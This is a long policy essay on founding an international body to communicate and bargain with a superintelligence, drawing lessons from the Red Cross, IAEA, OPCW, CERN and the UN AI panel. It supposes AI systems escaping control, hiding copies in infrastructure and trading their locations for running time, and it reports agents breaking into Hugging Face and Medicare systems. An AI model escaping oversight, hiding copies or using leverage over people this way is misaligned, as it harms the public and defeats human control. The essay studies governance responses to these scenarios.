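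ICRC delegates normally report abuses to the authority holding the prisoners, not to the public. The rules of the International Criminal Court protect them from having to testify. In 2003 delegates repeatedly told the American-led forces in Iraq that soldiers were mistreating detainees, including at Abu Ghraib prison. The public learned of the mistreatment from photographs that CBS broadcast in April 2004, and the ICRC's report leaked the following month. The ICRC's public silence had preserved its access to the prisoners, but the mistreatment continued for months after its first warnings.

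Confidentiality would be even harder for a contact body. A system might tell an envoy in confidence that one of its copies is inside a water company's network. People could die if the envoy kept the secret, but revealing it might end the talks and teach other copies never to trust an envoy. The body should tell the system at the start which kinds of information it will pass on, and to whom. The system might then say less, but letting it confide something the envoys were always going to reveal would do more damage.

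The war in Gaza is a closer parallel to a bargain with an AI. After October 2023 Hamas did not let ICRC delegates visit its Israeli hostages, and Israel stopped their visits to Palestinian detainees. The ICRC could not compel either side. But whenever the two sides agreed on an exchange, ICRC delegates could collect the hostages and bring them out, as they did with the last 20 living hostages on 13 October 2025. Neither side had to trust the other to carry out the handover. A contact body could do the same if an AI and the people negotiating with it both wanted an exchange in which the AI revealed the location of a hidden copy in return for running time.

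Few AI proposals copy the Red Cross. The closest is probably Forethought's idea of an independent organisation that would broker deals between companies and their models. Like the Red Cross, it would depend on a reputation for keeping its word to both sides.

### The UN's panel on AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the only one of the five bodies that deals with AI. States decided in September 2024 to create it, and the following August they adopted its rules without a vote in the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its 40 members serve for three years in their personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. One of the two heads must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one, and the posts went to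 Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that there were more than 2,600 candidates for the panel. Ressa told reporters that the members come from 37 countries and that the panel includes only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

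Its powers are modest. Each year it writes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report, with shorter briefs if it thinks they are necessary. It summarises existing research and has no right to enter a laboratory or demand documents. The UN funds it from existing resources and voluntary donations, which donors must disclose. The UN General Assembly also limited it to non-military matters. A contact body with the same limit could miss the most dangerous case, a superintelligence in a defence ministry's data centre.

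The United States opposed even this panel. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the American delegate demanded a recorded vote and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States lost by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that Washington also said it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies. Two of the 40 experts are nevertheless American, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

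The lopsided vote made the panel look more secure than it is. The panel's preliminary report in July 2026 estimated that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. The United States, which voted against the panel, therefore has jurisdiction over most of the machines on which a superintelligence might run. The panel can work despite this because it reads published research, but a contact body would need to enter the buildings where the machines are kept.

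Ukraine abstained because of Russia's nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain urged the members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. A contact body should expect much fiercer arguments over its envoys and should settle their appointments before anyone needs them.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI responded to the Hugging Face attack with its first brief, announced on 21 September 2026 in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief finds that the attack combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, and suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. It came two months after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, which is quick for 40 experts from around the world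 who have to agree on the wording. During an escape, however, someone would need to give practical advice on the first day.

*The UN's New AI Panel* (Fair Observer, 2026) criticized the panel in April as too broad to deal with AGI. It preferred the recommendations of a separate expert group, convened by former presidents of the General Assembly, which wants a global observatory, international certification, a dedicated UN agency and an emergency session of the Assembly. The September brief partly answers this criticism, because it is entirely about misaligned agents and loss of control. But an agency might be able to act on a danger that the panel can only describe.

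Guterres wants something stronger, and at a summit in Barbados in November 2026 he called for a worldwide framework for managing AI risks within a year, with "independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that he also said the institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, were not adequately equipped for the shift of power to a few companies and people. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

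### What a contact body could combine

| | CERN | IAEA | OPCW | ICRC | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding instrument | 1953 convention | Statute in force since 1957 | Convention in force since 1997 | Swiss association of 1863, with tasks under the 1949 Geneva Conventions | 2025 General Assembly resolution |
| Members and votes | 25 states, one vote each | About 180 states; board of 35 | 193 states; council of 41 | 15–25 Swiss citizens; states have no vote | 40 experts who work by consensus |
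| Funding | Compulsory dues | Compulsory dues and gifts | Mainly compulsory dues | Voluntary, mostly from governments | Existing UN resources and gifts |
| Access to sites | Its own laboratory | Declared nuclear sites, and others under the additional protocol | Any site in a member state, though never tested by a challenge | Prisoners of war and interned civilians by right, others by consent | None |
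| Speed | Years for a new machine | 24 hours' notice or less under the protocol | Up to five days from notice to entry | Quick where delegates already work and both sides agree | Two months for its first brief |
| Protection from interference | Host states cannot enter freely | Weak against military force | 31 votes needed to stop a challenge inspection | Delegates need not testify at the International Criminal Court | Members serve in their personal capacity |

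Some of these features fit together easily. Compulsory dues would free a contact body from depending on donors, and a host agreement like CERN's would protect its offices. The body's director could order an inspection that only a large majority of the council could stop. Permanent staff near the biggest data centres, like the IAEA's at Zaporizhzhia, could arrive within an hour or two. The UN panel's limit on members from the same employer would also make sense for the body's experts, since many people who understand frontier AI work for a handful of companies.

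Inspection and confidential talks are harder to combine. The IAEA's inspectors are useful because they report what they find, whereas ICRC delegates are often given access because they keep their findings confidential. If the same person did both jobs, neither the developer nor the system would confide in her. Separate staff would help only if the envoys received none of the inspectors' secrets and disclosed only what they had said they would. A superintelligence might reasonably doubt this, since both groups would have the same director. Two organisations would be more convincing, with the inspectors in an agency like the one the 400 scientists want and the envoys in a small body modelled on the ICRC. But the two would have to cooperate within hours, and they might quarrel over who was in charge.

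A wide membership also makes it hard to act quickly, because nearly 200 states can't supervise a live conversation. The full membership could set the envoys' limits beforehand, a small council could approve lasting agreements, and the director could grant short truces without further approval. This would give the director a great deal of power for a day or so, but otherwise the system would have to wait until ministers could meet.

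None of these bodies was built to deal with anything more capable than its founders. CoinGeek quotes Csaba Kőrösi, a former president of the UN General Assembly, as saying that humanity "has never met intelligence higher than ours". The IAEA can catch a cheating state partly because its scientists understand enrichment about as well as the state's own do. Inspectors facing a superintelligence would be looking for tricks that no human had thought of, though they could still check simple physical facts, such as whether a building's power was off.

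Human hackers have already targeted two of these organisations. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers outside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network, while the organisation was investigating a nerve agent attack in England. In 2022 the ICRC discovered that intruders had been in its servers for 70 days and had reached the data of more than 515,000 people. A superintelligence would probably be better at breaking into computer systems than either group. The contact body should therefore keep its signing keys and its envoys' limits either on paper or on computers with no outside connection, and assume that the superintelligence has read everything else.

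## The mandate, the legal form and the consent of states

A contact body could copy the best rules of every older institution and still lack the authority to apply them, because others must grant its powers. It could study published research without permission, but it could cut off electricity to a data centre in another country only with that government's consent. Its mandate, which sets out the tasks and powers its founders give it and the limits on them, could fall anywhere between these two examples.

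### Six powers and who has to agree to them

The table lists the powers a contact body might want, roughly in order of how much consent each one needs.

| Power | Whose consent it needs | What happens without that consent |
|---|---|---|
| Study and rehearse | Its founders; also developers, for work with unreleased models | It practises with models that anyone can buy |
| Receive reports | Developers, or governments that can compel them | It learns of events from the news |
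| Advise | Whoever has to decide what to do | It publishes advice that nobody has to read |
| Speak to the system | The owner of the machines and its government; for a single channel, everyone else who could reply | It is shut out, or becomes one more unauthorised voice |
| Make promises | Whoever controls the thing promised | It can promise only its own money and conduct |
| Order containment | The government of each country where the system runs, or the UN Security Council | It can only ask |

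Even a developer that wanted to report to the body might not be free to do so. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export, so a technical report to a team from ten countries might need a licence. A government laboratory would probably classify the whole event. The body could avoid much of this trouble by asking only about behaviour: what the system did and when, whether it answers messages, and whether it is still running.

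On 30 January 2020 the World Health Organization declared the new coronavirus an international emergency and advised against restricting travel. Many governments restricted it within days, because they had never promised to follow the organisation's advice. A frightened minister would ignore a contact body's advice in the same way. The body should therefore ask states in advance for something much smaller than a promise to obey it, for example a promise that nobody will answer the system before calling the body and waiting an hour.

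To speak to the system, the body needs consent both to reach it and to keep everyone else from replying. If the system runs in one sealed data centre, the owner and its government can grant both. If it has escaped onto the internet, the body needs nobody's permission to hear from it, but every other government and company would have to agree not to answer.

An envoy who makes a promise usually commits something that belongs to someone else, such as a company's chips or a government's restraint. Diplomats have long handled this with full powers, a document in which a state names the person who may commit it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a commitment by someone without that authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. The convention covers treaties between states and would not apply to a bargain with an AI, but the envoys could carry similar papers.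 Without them, an envoy could honestly offer only to ask for approval. One government might authorise running the AI on its territory for up to 30 days, and another might authorise only storing its weights.

Only the Security Council could order containment everywhere. Its binding decisions apply to all UN members, including those that had no vote. In 2004, for example, it required every state to outlaw helping terrorists and other private groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and no parliament had to ratify the decision. It could in theory order every state to disconnect an escaped system within a day. But the United States or China would very likely veto the order if the system were running in its own defence ministry. The contact body has little reason to want this power, since a system would trust the body's envoys less if they could also switch it off.

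### Three legal forms

A private foundation is the quickest form to set up. In Switzerland, a founder signs a deed before a notary, puts in some money and registers the foundation, and no foreign government has to agree. The foundation can study, rehearse and hire envoys. It can also sign legally enforceable contracts with developers. A developer might agree to call the foundation within an hour of receiving a demand from one of its models, and to let the foundation connect its own terminal.

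Private organisations have conducted important talks. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a foundation in Geneva, brokered a ceasefire in December 2002 between Indonesia and separatist rebels in the province of Aceh. The ceasefire collapsed within six months. Another private group, led by the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari, brokered a peace agreement in 2005 that has lasted. One difference was that the European Union and several Southeast Asian states sent monitors, who checked that the rebels gave up their weapons and that the army withdrew troops. The monitors were not the only reason the agreement lasted, because the tsunami of December 2004 had also made both sides readier to settle. Still, a private contact body would probably need governments to supervise any agreement it negotiated.

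The body would also depend on those governments not to interfere with it. In 2010 the US Supreme Court upheld a law against giving "material support" to foreign groups that the government has listed as terrorists, even when that support is training in how to settle disputes peacefully. If a country passed a similar law about an escaped AI, an envoy who answered the AI's message could go to prison.

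An intergovernmental organisation, which states create through an agreement under international law, would be much safer from this kind of interference. Its members could grant its staff immunity from prosecution, give its inspectors a right of entry and commit to paying it yearly dues. But treaties are slow to take effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, powerful misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. If he is even roughly right, a treaty begun now would take effect too late for the first such emergency.

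States can shorten the wait for a treaty to take effect by agreeing to apply it provisionally. Syria did this in September 2013, when it accepted the duties of the Chemical Weapons Convention a month before they formally took effect there. Governments could write a contact treaty in advance and promise to apply it as soon as an agreed trigger occurs. They would still have to negotiate the text first, which usually takes longest.

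The third form is a private body to which states later give tasks by treaty. The Red Cross is a famous example, and the World Anti-Doping Agency is a more recent one. The agency began in 1999 as a Swiss foundation, with governments and the Olympic movement sharing the cost equally. Sports federations accept its code and impose it on their athletes. Governments could not easily sign up to a private body's code, so in 2005 they adopted a UNESCO convention promising to support the agency's work. A contact body could develop in the same way, first signing contracts with developers and then receiving tasks by treaty once governments had seen it work.

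This form suits a contact body best, because it can begin without states and gain powers one at a time. But states may refuse to give tasks to an organisation they did not design, particularly if its founders have already chosen the staff and the home country. States can also use their funding to influence the organisation. The United States withheld its 2024 dues of about $3.6 million from the World Anti-Doping Agency during a dispute over how the agency handled a case involving Chinese swimmers.

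### What the Reparation opinion allows

A foundation gets its legal personality from the country where it registers. It was less clear how an intergovernmental organisation gets personality in international law until the question had to be settled after a murder.

On 17 September 1948, gunmen from the Zionist militant group Lehi killed the UN's mediator in Palestine, Count Folke Bernadotte, in Jerusalem. The UN wanted to claim compensation from the government responsible, but normally only states brought such claims, and the UN Charter did not explicitly make the UN a legal person in international law. The General Assembly therefore asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could bring one.

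The court answered yes in April 1949, in an advisory opinion usually called *Reparation for Injuries*. It reasoned that member states had given the UN tasks, such as keeping the peace and making agreements with its own members, that it could not carry out without rights of its own, so they must have meant it to be a legal person. The Charter did not mention a power to claim for harm done to the UN's staff either, but the court held that an organisation also has the powers given to it "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". A mediator who had to rely on his own country for protection could hardly be independent of it, so the UN had to be able to protect him itself.

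The judges found unanimously that the UN could claim for its own losses, and by 11 votes to 4 that it could claim for the harm to the victim. In 1950 Israel paid the UN $54,628.

Suppose a treaty told a contact body only to "conduct talks with a superintelligence". By the court's reasoning, the body could probably sign messages in its own name, keep confidential records and demand compensation from a government that jailed an envoy, because it could not do its work without these powers. It could not use the same argument to promise the system a year in a data centre that belonged to someone else.

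The court has also shown that implied powers have limits. In 1996 it refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about whether using nuclear weapons would be legal. It held that the organisation's task was to deal with the health effects of such weapons, and that their legality fell outside that task. A contact body that relied on implied powers in an emergency could find out years later that it had exceeded them. Its founders should therefore write down its important powers and the promises that no envoy may ever make, such as a promise of access to weapons.

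Israel was not yet a member of the UN when the court gave its opinion. The judges thought this did not matter, because the fifty founding states had represented the vast majority of countries and could create an organisation that non-members also had to recognise. A contact body founded by twenty governments could not count on the same recognition.

Being accepted as a legal person would not give the contact body a right to enter any country. Under a basic rule of international law, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not agreed to it. China might have to accept that the body exists and can bring a claim, but it could still refuse to admit inspectors. If every state except the United States and China joined the treaty, it would cover about a tenth of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers, based on the UN panel's estimate of where they are.

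A government can also bind itself without a treaty. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France's public statements about ending atmospheric nuclear tests were legally binding because France had intended them to be. A president could declare that her government will route any contact through the body and respect certain kinds of promises its envoys make. Her country would owe this duty to other states, not to the AI, and those states could hold her successor to it.

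### What governments had accepted by late 2026

The American government preferred to let companies supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that it is one page long and that the president called the approach "self-policing".

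The signatories promised four layers of checks. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and appoint a board committee to receive the reports. The accord's text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, mentions models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which would have covered both the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins. But the reports go to the company's own board, not to a foreign government or an international body. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not set up a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could describe the same behaviour differently.

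The accord does contain one opening for a contact body. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use a meeting to adopt a common rule on who answers a system that makes demands. The rule would need no law or UN vote, but any company could drop it, like the rest of the accord, when it became inconvenient.

Trump also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and asked for a federal definition within 60 days, Business Standard reports. If American officials apply the term even to a chatbot on a tax website, a treaty about "superintelligence" could seem to cover every AI product in the country, and American negotiators would have good reason to reject it. The contact body's charter would therefore need its own definition, preferably one based on what a system does.

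In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by the start of February 2027. According to Crowell & Moring, it will consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure. Its task is to keep America in the lead, so it is unlikely to recommend sharing control of anything. It could still recommend that the government decide in advance which official should receive a developer's report that a system is making demands. A contact body would need to be able to reach that official, whatever else the United States agreed to.

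The closest thing to international consent is the channel for AI incidents that the United States announced on 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping. The United States also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The two governments did not give the channel any authority to talk to an AI. Before either could warn the other about a system, they would have to decide what counts as an incident, and the November exchange was an obvious place to start. A contact body would need the same definition for its own triggers and could borrow theirs.

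But neither government wanted to slow down. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown, and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to exclude China from global AI governance. China might suspect the same of a contact body founded by America's allies. The United States has opposed even a UN panel that only writes reports.

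At the UN Security Council in September, AI companies as well as smaller states called for outside control. Altman said that developers should not train an AI system without a strong case that it would stay under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. He also warned against leaving advanced AI in the hands of a few companies or countries. The White House's rejection of any new global structure would rule out American membership in an intergovernmental contact body for now, but it would not stop a private foundation from signing contracts with American companies.

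### The developers' essays of 30 November

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals on 30 November 2026. Neither proposal includes a contact body, but both are relevant to how much outside authority the companies would accept.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman defend their proposed limits on AI's abilities. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they argue that an AI far beyond human understanding could be hard to control even if its makers designed it to follow human intentions. They write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future, and they ask other leading developers to make the same commitment.

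One proposal is to compare models across companies using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. Developers can calculate perplexity for any language model, and the results are comparable if everyone uses the same text. Because perplexity indicates a model's general capability, not whether it has aims of its own, an inspector could use it to decide which models to watch but not when to initiate contact.

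OpenAI's limits are meant to ensure that nobody ever has to bargain with a superintelligence, so the company could reasonably see a contact body as planning for the failure of its policy. But in *our principles*, the company expects periods when it will have to work with governments and "international agencies" to solve serious safety problems before going further, though it doesn't commit to obeying an agency.

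Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for a law. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he wants to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists his five principles:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
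- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block those it judged unsafe.
- Every company would have to take in embedded evaluators, as Anthropic already has.
- A powerful new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop its successors.
- Companies would have to meet set safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

Most of the powers in this plan would go to the American government. If Congress passed it, officials could order containment inside the United States, at least until a system escaped. Evaluators could spot problems early, and Amodei's earlier three-step plan had them report incidents. The rules for internal use matter most for first contact, since a developer's staff will probably meet a superintelligence before its customers do.

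The waiting period would also give outsiders two or three months to examine a new model before it began to change the next one, and a contact body could use the time to practise with it. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). It has also put off the first stage of training its next advanced model by at least six weeks, until January, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. A company that voluntarily accepts such a delay might also accept a contact clause, which would impose almost no burden until somebody had to use it.

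Amodei doubts that voluntary promises are enough. InfoCom reports that he thinks a single company going back on its commitments could endanger the public. This concern applies even more to a single channel, because one private reply could defeat it. Amodei had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. But the Tribune cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing advanced models after the public calls to slow down.

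His policy towards China could also make contact harder to coordinate. He wants the United States to seek agreement with China on safety and praises the new incident channel. He also wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and end China's remote access to data centres, InfoCom reports. Both aims make sense if the goal is to stay ahead while avoiding an accident. But Chinese officials who believe that America is trying to keep them behind will be slow to report their own accidents, because doing so would reveal how far they had got.

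The essays did not satisfy people who want stricter rules. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts Amodei's assumption that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small, and he considers Anthropic's own standards woefully inadequate. If Mowshowitz is right, a contact body would be needed more under the plan than Amodei supposes.

### Would a state keep the system for itself?

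A government that discovered a superintelligence in one of its data centres might never tell the contact body. It could classify the project, guard the site with soldiers and ask the system for better weapons. Altman and Brockman acknowledge that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. No charter would stop a nuclear power from breaking its promise to report such a system, and a state that suspected its rival of doing so would be tempted to do the same.

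The history of nuclear accidents supports this fear but also offers some hope. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union told the world nothing for almost three days. It announced the accident only after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months later, states adopted a convention that requires a government to warn others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. The Soviet Union and the United States both signed it while each had thousands of warheads aimed at the other.

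The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar bargain in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other at once of any accident or unauthorised act that might set off a nuclear weapon. They did so because each feared that the other would mistake an accident for an attack, not because they trusted each other. A state that noticed strange traffic from a rival's data centre could likewise mistake an AI acting on its own for an attack by that rival.

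But AI leaves no radioactive cloud, so a government might expect to keep its secret much longer than the Soviet Union did. Suppose it values a secret deal with the system at 100, a deal through the shared channel at 60, and being discovered and attacked by a rival at −100. It should keep the talks secret only if it thinks the chance of discovery is below 20%. If it values the shared deal at only 20, that threshold rises to 40%.

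These numbers are invented, but they show what a contact body could influence. It could make the shared deal worth more, for instance by guaranteeing the host country first use of any medicine the system designs. Spies would make secrecy riskier. Stalin knew about the atomic bomb before Truman mentioned it to him, even though the Manhattan Project was among the best-guarded secrets of the Second World War. The calculation assumes that the rival would use the channel too. A government that expects the rival to cheat will value the channel at much less than 60.

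No government can keep an escaped system to itself, because the system can write to other governments, and each has to worry about what it is offering the others. Rivals may therefore prefer an agreed channel for a system that has escaped, while refusing one for a system they still hold. A first agreement could cover only systems that no state or company controls. This would leave out a superintelligence in a military laboratory, which a government would be most tempted to keep secret, but governments would have far less reason to refuse the agreement.

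An agreed channel between states can still fail when it is needed. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A contact agreement should therefore state what happens if one party doesn't answer. For example, it might allow the other parties to acknowledge the system's messages but not to offer it anything.

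### Which powers are attainable now

A group with some funding could start studying and rehearsing first contact now, using publicly available models. It would learn more if a few developers gave it access to unreleased models, and Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators suggests that at least one might.

The contact body could obtain some reports. Australia is considering compulsory reporting, and the accord's auditors will presumably see incidents at six companies. The body could ask those companies to add a contract clause allowing their auditors to share the same facts with it. It would still receive nothing from Chinese developers or any military laboratory, and it could not take their silence as evidence that all was well.

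Some smaller governments would probably welcome advice, because they have few experts and could face an escaped system even if they have never built one. The Medicare break-in put Australia in roughly this position. The United States and China would be more likely to consult their own agencies, but the body could still offer them a draft reply that the other side has also seen, which those agencies cannot.

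A limited power to speak may be achievable. Developers could agree by contract that their staff will only acknowledge a message and then call the body. This would cover a system on a signatory company's premises, as long as the government did not step in. Amodei describes some forms of coordination between companies as legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements among rivals. An agreement on whom to call should raise far fewer legal problems than one on the pace of development. For escaped systems, the body would need the consent of at least the United States and China, which could discuss the matter through the incident channel.

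The body could obtain the power to make promises only about what it owns, such as money in escrow. The power to store an AI's weights might come next, because storage requires little of the developer or the government. Giving an escaped system running time would require written authority from a government, and none has offered it. The body could not obtain the power to order containment, and seeking it would be a poor use of its influence, since Congress is already considering how to give that power to officials who can send the police.

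## Legitimacy and neutrality

Envoys with proper authorization from governments could legally answer a superintelligence, but they would still be a few dozen people speaking for eight billion, most of whom had never heard of them. According to the Centre for International Law, Truby asks who could legitimately speak for humanity. His single channel only partly settles this, because states can agree on where messages should go without agreeing on who has the right to write them.

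Small groups have spoken for Earth before. On 16 November 1974, according to American Scientist's *Who Should Speak for the Earth?*, a team led by the astronomer Frank Drake beamed 1,679 binary digits towards a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. The team had about four people, according to *SETI and Democracy*, by the astrophysicist Peter Hatfield and the legal scholar Leah Trueblood. Any answer would take about 50,000 years to arrive, so few people had a pressing reason to object. By 2008 the senders of another message felt they should consult more widely, and half a million users of the social network Bebo took part. A body managing contact with a superintelligence would have far more to lose by sending the wrong message.

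### The right to speak and the belief in that right

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. In the normative sense, an institution is legitimate if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and attaching penalties or benefits to them. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate if people widely believe it has this right.

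A contact body could have public acceptance without the right to negotiate, or the reverse. When Hatfield and Trueblood asked members of the British public who should answer aliens, some suggested the broadcaster David Attenborough or the Queen. Many people would happily have accepted Attenborough, but his popularity would not entitle him to trade away other people's electricity. A committee created by a sound treaty might have every right to negotiate and still be unknown outside a few foreign ministries.

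The body needs the public to see it as legitimate because people are more likely to leave the single channel to the envoys if they accept the envoys as their representatives. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, says the beliefs behind such acceptance depend on visible authorship, intelligible reasons and credible second looks. For a contact body, this would mean that people know who sent a message, can follow the reasons for it, and trust someone outside the team to review it.

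The body's right to act also matters in practice. Buchanan and Keohane argue that people have a reason to follow a legitimate institution's rules whatever they think of a particular rule. If the body is legitimate, a minister who thinks its envoys' opening message is foolish would still have a reason not to send her own. If her only reason for holding back were that she liked the message, she would abandon the agreement once she disliked one.

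### Three tests for a global institution

Buchanan and Keohane begin by rejecting simpler standards of legitimacy. State consent cannot confer legitimacy by itself, because some governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. The body would still need that consent to enter a data centre. The consent of democracies carries more weight, but weak democracies often have little choice but to join an institution, and voters have very little control over officials when a long chain of delegation separates them. A contact body's chain would be particularly long, running from voters through parliament, minister and council to the envoy who communicates with the superintelligence. A world democracy would shorten the chain, but no worldwide political community exists to run it.

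They therefore treat the continuing consent of democratic states as normally necessary but not sufficient, and add three tests.

Minimal moral acceptability requires that an institution not persist in serious injustice, especially by violating the least disputed human rights, such as physical security, liberty and subsistence. Suppose a system offers to reveal its hidden copies if the government diverts a town's electricity to the system's data centre for three winter months. Envoys who accepted would deprive the townspeople of heating, and a body that kept making such deals would fail the test. A two-hour power cut that spares the hospital is harder to judge but probably acceptable.

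Comparative benefit means that the institution provides something people could not otherwise get. Its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do significantly better and switching would not be too disruptive. A competent contact body should easily meet this standard at present, because the alternative is whichever engineer is on shift. But if the United States and China set up a joint team with access to both countries' data centres, that team could probably do more. The contact body ought to hand over its keys and records to that team, even if its own charter were better.

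An institution fails the test of institutional integrity if its conduct differs egregiously from its stated procedures or goals. Buchanan and Keohane's main example is the UN's Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq, while under sanctions, sell oil to pay for food. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies, and 3,614 companies sold it $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods. More than half of the companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and the UN bodies in charge did not follow their own rules on accountability. Buchanan and Keohane also cite evidence that the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending rules in the 1990s for countries with powerful patrons. A contact body would show similar favoritism if it sent inspectors to a start-up within an hour but gave the largest frontier developer a week to prepare.

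These tests were meant to allow exceptions. An institution that fails one or two may still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, the situation without it would be bad enough, and it has the resources and the will to correct its faults. During first contact, a director could claim that almost any decision met the first two conditions. Whether the exception places any real limit on the body therefore depends on its willingness to correct itself, which outsiders would have to judge from its behaviour in exercises.

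A contact body is also hard to judge in advance because two of the tests look for persistent injustice or a pattern of broken procedures, and a body that has never met a superintelligence has no such record to examine. Buchanan and Keohane suggest using openness as a substitute. If a seller won't let a mechanic look at a used car, a buyer can reasonably assume the worst, and outsiders can do the same when an institution withholds what they need to evaluate it. The contact body could let outside inspectors examine its finances, exercises and small practice deals with existing models. It could not be equally open during live talks, which is a good reason to be open about everything else.

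### Where the authority could come from

Scientific expertise is the most popular source of legitimacy, at least in Britain and for contact with aliens. In September 2019 the polling firm Survation asked 2,000 British adults, on behalf of Hatfield and Trueblood, who should determine humanity's response to an unambiguous alien message. AOL's *Is there anybody out there?* (2019) reports that 39.4% chose scientists, 14.8% politicians and 11% a worldwide referendum, while 22.6% did not know. Gizmodo reports 12.3% for a citizens' assembly, but the paper gives 11%. People who answered in person often wanted a mixture of these options. One sitting member of parliament said only that they did not want the referendum.

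This evidence is about what people believe, and those beliefs may not last. Times Higher Education's *Reform UK voters feel scientists are not ‘on their side’* (2026) reports that 63% of people in a British survey have high trust in scientists, but that Reform UK supporters trust them least. An AI emergency that began in a laboratory might also damage the reputation of AI scientists.

Expertise also does not create a right to decide. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy", a term from the philosopher David Estlund. A surgeon may be right that a patient needs an operation, but she still needs the patient's consent. Rost adds that people can safely delegate power to experts, such as central bankers, because they can monitor the results and take the power back. The paper is about a superintelligence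 that governs people, but the point also applies to those who negotiate with one. If the system made an offer that the envoys' scientists could not fully understand, the public would be trusting experts who were themselves trusting the system.

A vote of states would at least come from governments that people already recognise, but one vote per state matches neither population nor stakes. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, points out that under the philosopher Thomas Christiano's theory, international law would be illegitimate if states had equal votes but unequal stakes. In first contact, the stakes depend on the decision. Everyone has roughly the same stake in not dying, which favours weighting votes by population, so India should have far more say than Tuvalu. But only a few countries would have to give up chips or electricity, so stakes in that decision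 are less equal.

*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes how organisers choose ordinary people by lot for a citizens' assembly. They invite a random sample, hold a second lottery to match the members to the population by characteristics such as age and gender, and give them time to learn before they deliberate. Such assemblies can handle divisive questions. In Ireland, one recommended repealing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters ratified the change in 2018 (*The New Mathematics of Democracy*, 2026). But the voters made the final decision in Ireland. A world assembly of 100 people would contain about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and 4 Americans, and it is hard to imagine the American or Chinese government letting it decide anything.

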